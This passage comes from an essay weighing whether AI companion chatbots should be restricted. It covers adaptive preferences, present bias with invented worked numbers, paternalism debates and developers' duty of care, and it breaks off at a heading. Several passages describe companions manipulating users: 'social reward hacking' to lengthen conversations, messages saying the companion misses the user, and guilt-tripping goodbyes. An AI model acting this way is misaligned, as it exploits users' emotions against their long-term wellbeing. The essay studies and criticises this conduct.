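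Khader's second test is more useful here because someone could carry it out. Begon adds that what people say they would prefer in other circumstances can be a better guide than how satisfied they say they are. So it would help to ask the widower whether he would like a friend if one turned up, and even more to introduce him to a few people and see whether he enjoys their company. If he does, his contentment was partly resignation. If he has pleasant company available for six months and still goes home early to the chatbot, it is much harder to say that he is only settling for it, though he might be dependent on it, which is a different problem.

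Discounting what people say about their own lives has an ugly history. Begon reports that growing evidence suggests disabled people rate their own welfare no lower than other people do, and sometimes higher. Non-disabled people have found this so surprising that it is called the disability paradox, and one way to dismiss it is to say that disabled people have merely adapted. Philosophers still disagree about how disability affects welfare. The Blog of the APA's *How Disability Affects Well-being* (2025) contrasts Elizabeth Barnes, who holds that disability doesn't by itself make a life worse, with Peter Singer, who has held that disabled people's lives are typically worse. Barnes warns that misapplied theories of adaptive preference "can simply entrench pre-existing biases".

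Something similar could easily happen to companion users. A researcher with a busy social life hears the housebound woman say that the chatbot is good company, finds this sad, and decides that she has adapted. If the researcher would treat her unhappiness as evidence against the chatbot but treats her happiness as a symptom of adaptation, nothing she says can count in its favour. Her testimony deserves at least as much weight as the researcher would give a sociable person's praise of their friends.

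Begon also distinguishes being a good judge of your own welfare from being a good judge of what others owe you. The housebound woman may be right that the chatbot improves her life, but that doesn't entitle her local council to cut her carer's visits because she seems happy enough.

Even if a user's preferences have adapted to limited options, that is a weak reason to take an AI companion away. The fox can't reach the grapes, and removing the fruit he has settled for doesn't help him reach them. Someone who thinks the widower has settled for too little has a good reason to offer him company, but needs a separate argument for limiting the chatbot.

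All three families of theory give the same answer about many users. Someone who feels worse as the years go by, loses friends they would have kept, and wishes they had stopped earlier is worse off on any of them. The theories give different answers about people like the widower, who stays content, has no human friends and knows that his companion is software. Nobody knows how many such people there are.

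| Theory | Verdict on the contented user | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Better off, if the companion makes his whole life more pleasant than it would have been | Worse feelings later, or unhappiness he hasn't noticed |
| Bramble's hedonism | Gains less than he thinks, because repeated pleasures add nothing in themselves | Conversations that keep bringing new pleasures |
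| Desire satisfaction | Better off if he wants pleasant evenings; missing something if he wants someone to care about him | What he would want on reflection |
| Pallies's hedonic subjectivism | Has the conversation he enjoys, but not the affection he imagines | What he is disposed to take pleasure in |
| Objective list, if the companion is not a friend | Lacks an important good, which his contentment may or may not outweigh | Whether he would have had human friends without it |
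| Objective list, if the companion is a friend | Has friendship, perhaps of a lesser kind | Whether the companion works for his good or for his continued use |

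## Weighing comfort now against loss later

If everyone agrees on a measure of welfare, whether it covers only the widower's moods or also his real friendships, step 3 of the argument becomes a matter of adding up gains and losses. A companion might make this month much easier for him and the following year slightly worse, and someone has to work out which effect is larger.

### Adding up the months

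Let *u*₁ be the difference the companion makes to his welfare in month one, compared with the life he would otherwise have had, *u*₂ the difference in month two, and so on. The simplest way to combine them is to add them up:

total = *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

The following numbers are invented, to show how the reasoning works. The companion adds 3 points in the first month, when the widower's nights are at their worst. It then costs him half a point in each of the next twelve months, because he sees less of his sister and his friends. The total is

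3 − (12 × 0.5) = −3

so he ends up worse off, even though no single month after the first is much worse than it would have been. It takes six of those months to cancel out the first one, so the length of the loss matters as much as its size. That is worth remembering when a long study finds only a small average effect, as Zhang and colleagues did over a year on Character.AI. A small loss can outweigh a larger comfort if it goes on for long enough.

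Economists usually also discount later welfare a little for each year of delay. At 5% a year, the later loss in the example falls from 6 points to about 5.8, too little to change the result.

### When now counts for more

The standard way to write present bias is to multiply everything later by a factor β (beta) below 1:

value to him now = *u*₁ + β(*u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)

In the example, this is 3 − 6β, which is positive when β is below 0.5. A user with a β of 0.4 therefore values the companion at +0.6 and chooses it, for a net loss of 3 points.

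A β of 0.4 would be extreme if applied to whole months. In *Present Bias*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015) stress that the bias is about now, which is closer to an evening than to a month. They warn that a model with monthly periods can make people look far more impatient than they are if each month's total results from thirty daily decisions.

So divide the month into thirty evenings. Each evening with the chatbot gives the widower 0.1 points and costs him 0.2 over the following year. With a β of 0.4, tonight's chat is worth 0.1 − (0.4 × 0.2) = +0.02, so he has it, and he makes the same choice tomorrow. But suppose he had to decide about the whole month in advance, on the first evening. Only that evening would count as now, and he would multiply everything else by 0.4:

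0.1 + 0.4 × (2.9 − 6) = −1.14

He would turn down the whole month if he had to choose it at once, yet he accepts it one evening at a time. This could explain why a man sets himself a one-hour cap in the morning and removes it at eleven at night. Parfit (1984) quotes David Hume describing the same experience. Hume resolves to prefer the greater good when the choice is a year away, but as it gets closer "a new inclination to the present good springs up". O'Donoghue and Rabin call people who don't foresee this change naive, and think naivety explains why someone can predict hundreds of times that they will start a diet tomorrow.

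Choosing the companion doesn't prove that a user is present-biased. He may enjoy it more than the example assumes, or not realise that he will lose touch with people. Or his mistake may be projection bias, in which people misjudge what they will want later. A man in the first weeks of grief, for example, may find it hard to imagine wanting company again. O'Donoghue and Rabin worry that economists are too quick to blame present bias for behaviour with other causes. They think differences in how much people smoke, for instance, have far more to do with taste, price and peer pressure than with present bias.

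### An estimate from social media

The closest thing to a measurement of this problem comes from research on social media. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment in which an app recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments ended it was still 12 minutes a day lower than in the control group, which suggests that some of the use had been habit. Other participants could set daily limits on their phones, which took effect the next day. Using this tool was optional, but 89% did, and use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day. People were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks, which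 suggests that they did not expect to stick to their plans without it.

Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of participants' social media use, or an average of 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22% of people and over 100 minutes for 13%.

The 31% is a share of time, so it doesn't mean that 31% of users are harmed or that anyone is worse off overall. Allcott and colleagues point out that people can use a product more than they would like and still get a lot from it. In their experiment, people who cut down reported fewer signs of addiction, but their happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety didn't change significantly.

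There are also reasons to doubt that the number applies to AI companions. Some people stay on social media because their friends are there and they would miss out by leaving, but nobody else uses the widower's chatbot. On the other hand, a companion can send him messages saying it misses him, which might make stopping harder. Few of the people Guingrich and Graziano assigned to Replika kept using it after the trial, but they hadn't sought out a companion. One Character.AI user who had chosen the product told Zhang and colleagues that it was an unhealthy way of coping that "gives immediate gratification", and described spending hours on it anyway.

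So users probably do have self-control problems with AI companions, but the social media figure is a poor guide to how large those problems are. Researchers could get a better estimate by repeating the experiment with companion users, offering them a nightly limit that takes a day to remove and counting how many want it.

### Whose standpoint should count?

In the worked example, the present-biased user values the companion at +0.6 in month one. By month two the comfort is over and only losses remain, so he may wish he had never started. Someone who weights all thirteen months equally values the companion at −3.

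The widower's later self knows how things turned out, but he is biased too, because he no longer has to get through the first month of grief. Next spring, when he feels better, he may underrate how much the chatbot helped him over the winter.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer to judge from a standpoint before any of it has started, which is equivalent to setting β to 1 and using the plain sum. They acknowledge that economists have not agreed on this. Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, offer a way to reach the same answer without assuming that the present self is mistaken. Imagine thirteen selves, one for each month, who each give their own month full weight and every other month a weight of β. If a planner gives all thirteen an equal say, every month gets full weight from one self and β from the other twelve. The planner's total is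 therefore

(1 + 12β) × (−3)

which is negative whatever β is. This relies on later selves caring about earlier months, an assumption that Naik and Reck recognise is unconventional. If later selves ignored the past, the later months would get even more weight and the companion would look worse.

Behavioural economists who favour correcting present bias usually appeal to the person's own standards. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein explains that he and Richard Thaler assess nudges, which steer people without removing options, by whether they leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Present bias is therefore a reason to correct a choice only if the person would choose differently in advance. If the widower still wants two hours a night when he considers it calmly over breakfast, he isn't showing present bias, even if his sister thinks he is making a mistake.

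Allcott and colleagues apply a similar test to features, calling a feature addictive if people choosing in advance would prefer not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature that people would want more of is merely engaging. Asked at breakfast, the widower would probably decline a feature that makes the chatbot say it has one more thing to tell him whenever he says goodnight, but he might well keep the one that lets it remember the dance hall.

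This test assumes that the chatbot hasn't influenced what he wants over breakfast, but it may have. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) treats this as the central problem. Work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, often treats those wants as fixed. Socioaffective alignment also accounts for how a user and a system influence each other over the course of a relationship. Kirk and colleagues describe three dilemmas within a single person. The first, which appears in the worked example, is whether a system should satisfy a user's immediate preferences or challenge them for the user's long-term benefit. The others are how to keep one's choices one's own when the system helps to shape them, and how to balance AI company against the need for other people.

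They are particularly worried about "social reward hacking", where a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without anyone intending it. In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues found that people's first impressions of a warm chatbot overestimated how engaging they would find it later. Developers typically train models on ratings of single interactions, and a system trained only on such ratings is in effect trained with a β of zero.

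If ten years of easy conversation have lowered the widower's expectations of other people, his approval of the chatbot is partly a result of using it. That isn't enough to dismiss his approval, because people also come to endorse the lives their marriages and careers have led them into. It helps to ask whether he would still approve if he understood how he had come to feel that way. Kirk and colleagues quote a blogger who fell in love with an AI character without meaning to and later wrote, "I never thought I could be so easily emotionally hijacked." The blogger objected to the process as well as the result. If a user knew exactly how the product encouraged attachment, took a month off and chose to go back, their approval would deserve much more weight.

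### Parfit on future selves

The plain sum assumes that a person should care equally about every part of their future. Parfit (1982) denied this in *Personal Identity and Rationality*. He held that being the same person over time consists in links such as continuing memories, intentions and character. These links weaken over the years, and on his view it isn't irrational to care less about a future self when they are weaker.

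This argument doesn't do much to excuse the user in the example, because the links between a person's present and future selves weaken slowly. Parfit thought a person might be as closely connected to themselves in five months, or even five years, as to themselves in five minutes. A loss over the next twelve months therefore falls on someone the user has every reason to care about. The argument is more relevant to a fifteen-year-old whose habits might leave them friendless at sixty.

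Even then, Parfit didn't think the fifteen-year-old could ignore the sixty-year-old. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares future selves to future generations, who can be harmed by what people do now but "have no vote". A boy starts smoking, hardly caring that it may kill him in fifty years. If that older man is like a stranger to him, it is wrong for him to put the man's life at risk. Parfit concludes that great imprudence is immoral, and that this strengthens the case for preventing it, even by coercion.

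This is one of the strongest arguments for paternalism, but it applies only when people do themselves great harm for no good reason. Parfit also accepts that people do better to learn from their own mistakes, and that outsiders find it harder to know what is a mistake. The widower has a good reason to give up half a point a month, because he gets relief from grief, and when he bears the loss next year he will also have the benefit of having got through the winter. A teenager who gives up sleep, school and every friend for a chatbot is much closer to the boy who smokes.

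### When only some users lose

A developer or regulator has to think about all users at once. Suppose that only a share *f* of them suffer the later loss, while the rest simply gain 3 points. The companion is then worth 3 − 6*f* per person on average, so taking it away from everyone gains

6*f* − 3

per person, which is positive only if *f* is more than one half. If the restriction itself costs each person a one-off 1 point, in distress or inconvenience, the gain falls to 6*f* − 4 and the threshold rises to two thirds. More generally, restricting everyone pays only if

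*f* > (comfort + cost of restriction) ÷ later loss

The example favors restriction because it assumes that unharmed users gain nothing after the first month. If they kept gaining half a point a month, they would end the year 9 points up. In that case, even if restriction had no downsides of its own, three quarters of users would have to be harmed before a ban did more good than harm.

No one has measured *f*. The nearest figure is the 23% of people who showed the dependency pattern in Kirk and colleagues' trial, though the pattern isn't itself a loss of welfare. If 23% of users are harmed, the later loss would have to be more than 13 points, instead of 6, for a ban to be worthwhile, or more than 17 with the burden of restriction included. If 5% are harmed, the loss would have to be more than 60 points, or 80 with that burden. Losses that large are possible for someone whose life falls apart,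 but the year-long surveys didn't find them for the average user.

Making the chatbot less warm is easier to justify than removing it, because users give up less. In the trial, relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood after a chat by only about 2.5 points more than colder versions on a 100-point scale, and this advantage shrank over the month. They made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. Given the estimate of one extra dependency pattern for every 23 people, reducing warmth would do more good than harm if each extra case harmed its user by more than 23 times the comfort that an average user got from the added warmth. For emotional conversations with a warm model, compared with political ones with a cold model, the threshold is 11 times.

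It would be better still to restrict only the people who are being harmed, each of whom would gain 3 points, not counting any downside of the restriction itself. But this requires an accurate way to identify them. Suppose 100 users in every 1,000 are harmed, and a test correctly picks out 80 of them but also wrongly picks out 90 of the other 900. Restricting everyone the test picks out would gain 240 points for the harmed users and lose 270 for the unharmed ones. The test would do slightly more harm than good, even though it correctly classifies 80% of harmed users and 90% of unharmed users, because unharmed users outnumber harmed ones nine to one.

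### Grief and crisis

For someone in crisis, relief in the first month can be worth far more than 3 points. If a person would otherwise have lived 40 more years, at one point a month, their death would be a loss of 480 points. A one in 160 chance of the companion preventing that death would be worth 3 points, enough to cancel the net loss in the example. A chance of that size is plausible for a user at high risk of suicide.

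This has to be the net chance, after allowing for any deaths that chatbots make more likely. Kirk and colleagues mention lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users. If a companion raised the risk of death by the same small amount, that would count just as heavily against it. So a companion's safety in a crisis matters much more than how pleasant it is.

Present bias is also a poor description of someone in that state. If a person isn't sure of getting through the night, it makes sense to give tonight enormous weight, because the later months depend on it.

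Most bereaved people are not in that much danger, but similar reasoning applies in a weaker form. If the chatbot keeps the widower eating and going to work this winter, it may protect things he couldn't easily get back, such as his job. Some later losses are also hard to reverse. A friend whose calls he ignores for a year may stop calling for good. The chatbot may therefore be worth having four months after the funeral but not after two years, so he would need to reconsider whether to keep using it.

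### Old age

In the example, someone with less than six months to live may as well enjoy the chatbot, because they would die before the losses exceeded the first month's comfort. People sometimes say the same of anyone very old, but it is much less true of old people in general. For someone with a one-in-five chance of dying within the year, multiplying each later month's loss by the chance of being alive to experience it reduces the expected loss from 6 points to about 5.3, so the companion still leaves them worse off.

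A short future matters more if the harm takes decades to develop, as it might for a teenager who never learns to handle an argument. It also matters if an old person has few relationships left to displace, but the reason then is isolation rather than age, and many ninety-year-olds have active social lives. Treating age itself as a reason not to worry would neglect the losses of old people who still have friends.

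### When the losses fall on the worst off

The average gives a point the same weight whoever gets it. Many philosophers think benefits matter more when they go to people who are badly off, a view called prioritarianism. Suppose the harmed users are already badly off, and a point for them counts double. Ignoring any other downsides of restriction, the threshold for restricting everyone then falls from one half to one third.

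But the people who benefit may be the badly off. If the unharmed users are mostly housebound or friendless, and we double their points instead, the threshold rises to two thirds. Concern for the worst off therefore supports restriction only if they are the ones who lose, and the evidence doesn't yet show whether they are.

### Deciding before anyone knows

A regulator may have to act without knowing *f*. Suppose the evidence is so thin that the share of users harmed could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. With the numbers from the example and a restriction that costs 1 point, the average results per person are:

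| Policy | If 10% are harmed | If 80% are harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the companion available | +2.4 | −1.8 |
| Restrict everyone | −1 | −1 |

One approach is to use the best guess. If that is the midpoint, 45%, leaving the companion available is worth +0.3 and restricting it is worth −1, so the regulator should not restrict it.

A more cautious approach is to choose the policy whose worst plausible result is least bad. Naik and Reck consider a planner who uses this rule when it is unclear which of a person's preferences reflect their welfare. Applied to *f*, it favours restriction, because −1 is better than −1.8.

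A regulator could instead try to limit regret, the gap between the result of its policy and the best result it could have had. If it leaves the companion available and 80% of users are harmed, its regret is 0.8 points per person. If it restricts everyone and only 10% would have been harmed, its regret is 3.4 points per person. This rule favours keeping the companion available.

So "better safe than sorry" doesn't settle the matter, even for someone who accepts every number in the table. The cautious rule also depends heavily on what the regulator considers plausible. If good evidence ruled out anything above 60%, the worst result of leaving the companion available would be −0.6, and the rule would no longer favour restriction. The same would happen if restriction might cause a loss of 2 points instead of 1, which is quite possible for people who have had a companion for years.

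Narrowing the range is therefore valuable. A regulator or company could try a limit on a randomly chosen half of new users, who have no relationship to lose yet, and compare the two halves after a year. But while the trial ran, more people would form relationships that a later limit would disrupt. Restriction would then do more harm, so companionship would have to be harming a larger share of users to justify it.

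## The autonomy objection and the replies to it

Suppose the widower has weighed the gains and losses of talking to the chatbot, accepts that he will probably lose more than he gains, and wants to continue anyway. Step 5 of the argument holds that someone may still limit his use of it. Many people who accept the first four steps will reject this one.

The autonomy objection goes back to John Stuart Mill, who wrote that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign", a line that Groll (2018) quotes in *Paternalism and Rights*. On this view, a competent adult's private attachments are that person's business, even when they are unwise. People mostly live by this rule already. If a woman spends ten years devoted to a man who never remembers her birthday, her friends can tell her what they think of him, but neither they nor the government can forbid her to see him. It isn't obvious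 why an unwise attachment to an AI companion should be treated differently.

In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill against interfering with people for their own good. One is that interference tends to do more harm than good, partly because people know their own feelings and circumstances better than officials do. This can only create a presumption against interfering, since interference will sometimes do more good than harm. The other is that choosing for yourself is valuable whatever you choose. Mill thought a person's way of life is best "because it is his own mode". But he made an exception for people who would sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that makes their choices worth respecting. An AI companion would have to take over most of someone's life before this exception came close to applying.

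### What counts as paternalism

Several common limits on companions aren't paternalistic. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin counts an act as paternalistic only if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, lacks that person's consent, and is done solely because of a belief that it will promote that person's good. A reminder that the widower can dismiss doesn't interfere with his liberty or autonomy, any more than a warning on a cigarette packet does. He has consented to a nightly cap if he set it himself, and if the company imposed it to save on computing costs, it wasn't acting for his good. Step 5 therefore matters only for limits that stop him, that he hasn't agreed to, and that someone imposes for his sake.

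Joel Feinberg held that a person's life "belongs to him and to no one else". He accepted only soft paternalism, which stops people only when they haven't chosen "in a substantially voluntary way", as Arneson (1998) puts it in *Paternalism*. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, a passer-by may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist has to let him.

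Soft paternalism therefore justifies a pause much more easily than a ban. It might support limiting the widower's use of the chatbot for a week or two and explaining to him how it keeps people talking. If he understands this and still goes back to it, a soft paternalist has no reason to stop him again.

A hard paternalist might stop him even then. Conly (2013) defends hard paternalism in the book *Against Autonomy*, and describes a man who is about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. He won't believe your warning, so you grab his arm, and no sane person thinks you should have respected his decision. Conly argues that people value autonomy because they assume adults reason well about their own lives, and that psychologists have shown this assumption to be false in many situations. Smokers typically wish they had never started, yet education and high prices haven't stopped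 them. Conly concludes that the government should ban cigarettes, because leaving people to their mistakes is a poor way of respecting them.

Conly supports banning a choice only if it conflicts with the person's own long-term goals and the ban would work. The ban's benefits must also outweigh its drawbacks, including the psychological ones, and it must be the most efficient way to get the result.

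Banning companionship altogether would probably fail this test. One of Conly's clearest examples of a successful ban is New York City's ban on trans fats, which cut the share of restaurants using them from 50% to under 2%. Diners lost nothing, because nobody particularly wants trans fats and other fats taste just as good. But many companion users come for the warmth. Conly also warns that a ban on cupcakes would be pointless if people ate layer cake instead. A nightly limit would fail in the same way if the widower spent the time watching television alone or continued the conversation with another assistant.

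The hard paternalist's argument works much better against pushy goodbye messages, which anger users and which at least one companion app does without. Much like trans fats, these messages could probably be banned with little loss to users.

In a review of Conly's *Against Autonomy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Dworkin objects that Conly treats liberty as one good among others. Most of the bans in the book trade liberty for better health, but not everyone puts health first. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions, and some cancer patients refuse chemotherapy so that they can still have children. Dworkin grants that such cases aren't typical. Still, competent patients have an absolute right to decide about their own medical treatment, even badly. It would be strange if the widower could turn down chemotherapy but couldn't keep his chatbot. A hard paternalist could reply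 that the medical rule is wrong too, but few people would want to give it up.

### When a company doesn't offer the feature

The discussion so far has assumed that someone is interfering with the widower. A developer that never gives its assistant a romantic persona doesn't seem to interfere with him, just as a baker who doesn't make cupcakes doesn't take away anyone's freedom, because nobody owes him a product.

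Groll uses two cases to show why this may not follow. Doctors have warned Fatima that she could lose her hearing if she keeps going to loud concerts without earplugs. In the first case, her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she can't get to a show. This is plainly paternalistic. In the second case, Fatima could get there only by taking Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. He has every right to keep them, but many people would still call this paternalistic.

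Seana Shiffrin, whose account of paternalism Groll discusses, thinks people act paternalistically when they substitute their own judgement for someone else's, about matters that are properly that person's to control, because they regard their own judgement as better. They can do this by refusing to help, without breaking any ordinary rule about property. The motive makes the refusal paternalistic. If one company leaves out a romantic persona because it would be expensive to build, and another leaves out the same persona because it thinks adults can't be trusted with it, only the second acts paternalistically.

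Groll goes further and argues that such refusals violate a competent adult's right to be the only person who acts solely, or overridingly, for their own good. Anyone else needs authorisation to do so, though they often have it without asking, as when friends throw a surprise party or a professor makes students hand in drafts. If Groll is right, a developer can avoid much of the wrong by finding out whether its users want it to look after them in this way.

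Groll notes that if Rob mainly wants to avoid playing a part in Fatima's deafness, his refusal isn't straightforwardly paternalistic. Many developers could claim a similar motive. One way to check is to see how they react when a competitor offers the feature. A company that only wants to avoid taking part itself will let users leave, and might even help them take their chat history with them. If a company lobbies to ban everyone else's romantic personas, it probably wants to stop users from having them, or to stop the competitor.

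Shiffrin and Groll make a good case that refusing to supply something can be paternalistic, but this kind of paternalism isn't very serious in a competitive market. Rob's refusal keeps Fatima at home, while the widower goes to another app when the developer refuses him. If the developer wrongs him at all, the wrong is closer to an insult than to a loss of liberty.

### The only pub in the village

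How seriously a restriction wrongs a user depends on whether they have anywhere else to go. If one pub in a city refuses to serve a man for his own good, he can go to another, but the only pub in a village has much more power over whether he drinks in company. Most of the companion users in Elon's survey had used ChatGPT, so a single firm's decision could affect a large share of them. If the few companies with the best models all adopted the same limit, the effect would be much like that of a regulation nobody had voted for.

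Taking away something that people already rely on is also worse than never offering it. You have no duty to drive your neighbour to work. But if she has sold her car because you drove her for a year and told her she could count on you, you can't suddenly stop. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, describe a visually impaired user who doesn't register for a programme that helps people get around the city because an AI assistant already helps with that. If the developer then drops the feature, the user may be worse off than if it had never existed. They think the same problem arises when people rely on a system for love and companionship.

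When a companion's behaviour changes, the user also has nobody in the relationship to take it up with. If a friend turns cold, you can ask why and make up afterwards. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, points out that a provider can change how a companion behaves without having to answer for it within the relationship. The companion the user might reproach didn't make the decision. Lange argues that designing such a relationship is wrong unless something outweighs it, because it encourages users to expect a commitment that nobody in the conversation can honour.

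This supports caution about both building and removing companionship features. If a developer has doubts about a romantic persona, it is much better to disappoint people by not offering it than by removing it after two years.

### A developer's duty of care

Manzini and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or its AI lab DeepMind, set out what developers owe to people who form relationships with their systems. They first consider what makes human relationships appropriate, and identify benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. They intend these as a minimum, which leaves people free to decide what kind of relationship, if any, they want with an AI system.

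Care is the value that creates the most work for developers. It means committing to meet someone's needs, usually when one side has more power than the other, which is why doctors and therapists have special duties. Manzini and colleagues think the reasons for those duties also apply to developers once people depend on a system for something as basic as company, though they don't claim that the same rules apply directly. In some ways the user is in a weaker position than a patient, because a therapist can feel ashamed or lose a patient's respect, while a user's disappointment and anger don't affect a chatbot. The developer can also change the user's life at little risk to itself.

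In practice, this means that developers shouldn't design systems to create emotional dependence, for example by having a system tell users it missed them. They should also test for dependence, because it can arise unintentionally. If they have to discontinue a service, they should take steps to reduce the harm to its users. Manzini and colleagues suggest that developers could learn from therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance.

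The comparison with therapists is only partly convincing. People usually see a therapist to get better, and expect to stop at some point. The widower didn't ask for treatment, and a companion that kept a professional distance would offer little companionship. Meeting people's needs is also in tension with avoiding dependence, since people have good reason to depend on anything that reliably meets them.

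Still, a duty of care has a big advantage over step 5, because it mostly restricts the company rather than the user. Removing a line in which the chatbot claims to have been lonely all day doesn't override any decision the widower made, unless he asked for a chatbot that talks like that.

### Whether the user is choosing freely

The most promising reply to Mill is that some users aren't really choosing. Manzini and colleagues hold that emotional dependence makes people less able to make free and informed decisions. They borrow a test from medical ethics, under which consent is valid only if the person has the capacity to give it, knows the relevant facts, and decides voluntarily, by which they mean without control by other people.

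By that test, dependency differs from manipulation. If the widower keeps talking because he is grieving and the chatbot soothes him, nobody is controlling him. Even a very strong longing doesn't amount to control, since people also marry out of strong longing. But if he keeps talking because the chatbot has told him it will suffer when he leaves, a company's product is manipulating him, and his reason for staying is false.

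The obvious remedy for manipulation is to stop the manipulator, which may not be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a ban on making cigarettes with a ban on polluting the air. Both restrict manufacturers, but the cigarette ban protects smokers from a risk they chose to take, while people who breathe polluted air haven't consented to it. A rule against AI companions guilt-tripping users who say goodbye is more like the pollution ban, as long as users haven't knowingly agreed to the guilt-tripping. A user who asks for a jealous, clingy character in a romantic drama has agreed to it, so for that user the rule is more like the cigarette ban.

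Accepting the terms and conditions on the first day isn't enough to count as consent, because people often don't read them and can't know how they will feel later. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that some vulnerabilities emerge only through use. The widower may have been steady when he asked for help with the pension papers. A company that wanted his real consent would have to ask again after a few months and tell him what it had learned about people who use the chatbot as he does. But Teo and colleagues also think companions can support autonomy by helping people seek connection and develop their identity. Growing attachment therefore doesn't by itself show that a user is becoming less autonomous.

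The reply that the user's choice is impaired is easy to abuse. Once you call an attachment an addiction, you can dismiss whatever the user says in its defence, much as critics can dismiss what people say in defence of preferences they call adaptive. Conly complains that Feinberg stretches "involuntary" to cover people who are willing to act but aren't thinking very clearly. If unclear thinking is enough to make a choice involuntary, soft paternalism permits nearly everything that hard paternalism does, because most people think unclearly for part of every day.

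"Manipulation" is an equally flexible term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which people's judgment of whether a nudge was manipulative depended on whether the nudge suited their politics. People may likewise call AI romance manipulative because they find it distasteful. China's new rules forbid AI companions to "induce emotional dependence or addiction", according to TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* (2026). The rules put the burden on suppliers, but somebody still has to decide what counts as addiction.

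Evidence of impairment would help, provided it doesn't rest on disapproval of the choice. It would count if the widower had tried several times to cut down and failed, or if he believed that the chatbot was in pain whenever he logged off. Spending two hours a night with it or telling people that he loves it wouldn't count.

### Helping people do what they already want

Another reply to Mill is that a restriction may serve the user's own goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines weak paternalism as interfering only with the means people choose, and strong paternalism as interfering with their ends as well. If the widower wants to stay close to his sister and the chatbot is getting in the way, a weak paternalist could support a limit. But if he would rather spend his evenings talking to it about his wife than see anybody, he has made no mistake about means, and only a strong paternalist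 would interfere.

Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, similarly distinguishes between judging people by a standard within their own point of view and judging them by one outside it. But Ben-Moshe counts a person's "true" or "ideal" self as part of their point of view, and outsiders can easily read their own values into that self, perhaps by assuming that the widower's ideal self sings in a choir. Something he has said or done is much better evidence of what he wants. The better the evidence that a user wants a limit, the less need there is to impose one. If the widower has set himself a one-hour cap, for example, the company can simply enforce it.

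There may be an exception for people who never get round to limiting their own use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people who know they give too little weight to the future might agree in advance to a law that makes them wear seat belts. Some might support a nightly limit for everyone on the same grounds. But a seat belt barely inconveniences its wearer, and hardly anyone cares deeply about going without one. Many companion users would object strongly to a limit, so it is much harder to claim that they would have agreed to one.

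Outsiders also know less about the user's options. Dworkin's review points out that Mill said people care the most about their own well-being and know the most about their feelings and circumstances, not that they are the best judges of their own interests. Psychologists may know better which habits tend to end badly. But a researcher could be right that most people who talk to a chatbot for two hours a night would do better to ring a relative, without knowing that a particular widower's sister drinks, or that all his old friends were really his wife's.

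The company might know these things, because he may have told the chatbot. But if the company used what he confided to decide how much time he could spend with the chatbot, he would have a good reason to stop confiding in it.

### A fifteen-year-old

Mill's principle applies to adults. He thought that anyone who objects to paternalism toward a child bears the burden of proof. In another of Groll's cases, Rob does nothing wrong by keeping his ten-year-old daughter, Fatima, home from the concert. Shiffrin wouldn't call this paternalism, because she uses the word to mean treating competent adults like children.

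A fifteen-year-old is a harder case than a ten-year-old. Suppose a fifteen-year-old girl has talked to a romantic AI companion every night for six months. She sleeps badly and has stopped having lunch with her two closest friends. To set a limit, her parents need only good reason to think that the habit is harming her and that the limit would help. They don't have to show that the chatbot manipulated her or that she has tried to quit. Her own view still matters, partly because in three years she will be choosing her company without them. So they should explain the limit, listen to her objections, and relax it as she gets older.

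Groll's verdict assumes that Rob is entitled to decide for his daughter, and a company doesn't have a father's standing. But a company is responsible for what it supplies to children, and it can leave the romantic persona out of a teenager's version before she forms a relationship with it. For time limits, Manzini and colleagues raise the possibility of giving parents hard controls over a child's use and showing adults only a notice after a long session.

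Her age makes step 5 much easier to accept, but the other steps still have to hold. Perhaps she has told only the chatbot that she is gay, and her parents would throw her out if they knew. Cutting off her access to it could then harm her more than the lost sleep does.

### What the sister loses

The widower's sister has a complaint of her own, because she now has much less of her brother's company. Protecting other people from harm isn't paternalism, and Mill allowed it. So if this reply works, it avoids the autonomy objection completely.

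A sister whose brother stops spending Sundays with her because of an AI companion has a weak complaint, since she has no right to his time. She would have lost just as much if he had taken up golf or married someone who couldn't stand her, and nobody would restrict golf for that reason. The complaint is stronger when the user owes people something. Manzini and colleagues think a relationship with an AI system may be inappropriate, even if it benefits the user, when it leads the user to neglect loved ones who materially depend on them. A father who ignores his small children to talk to a chatbot wrongs them, and other people may step in. But their reason is the neglect, and they would have the same reason if he spent that time at the pub.

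Companions might also cause harm that is spread across many people, because each person who stays at home makes it slightly harder for everyone else to find company. If half the members of a choir stop coming, for example, the choir may close. No single member can fix that, which is usually a good reason for acting collectively. But the effect would have to be large to justify restrictions, and studies of displacement have found small average effects at most, so for now harm to others adds little to the case for restricting adults' use.

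### Stigma and mixed motives

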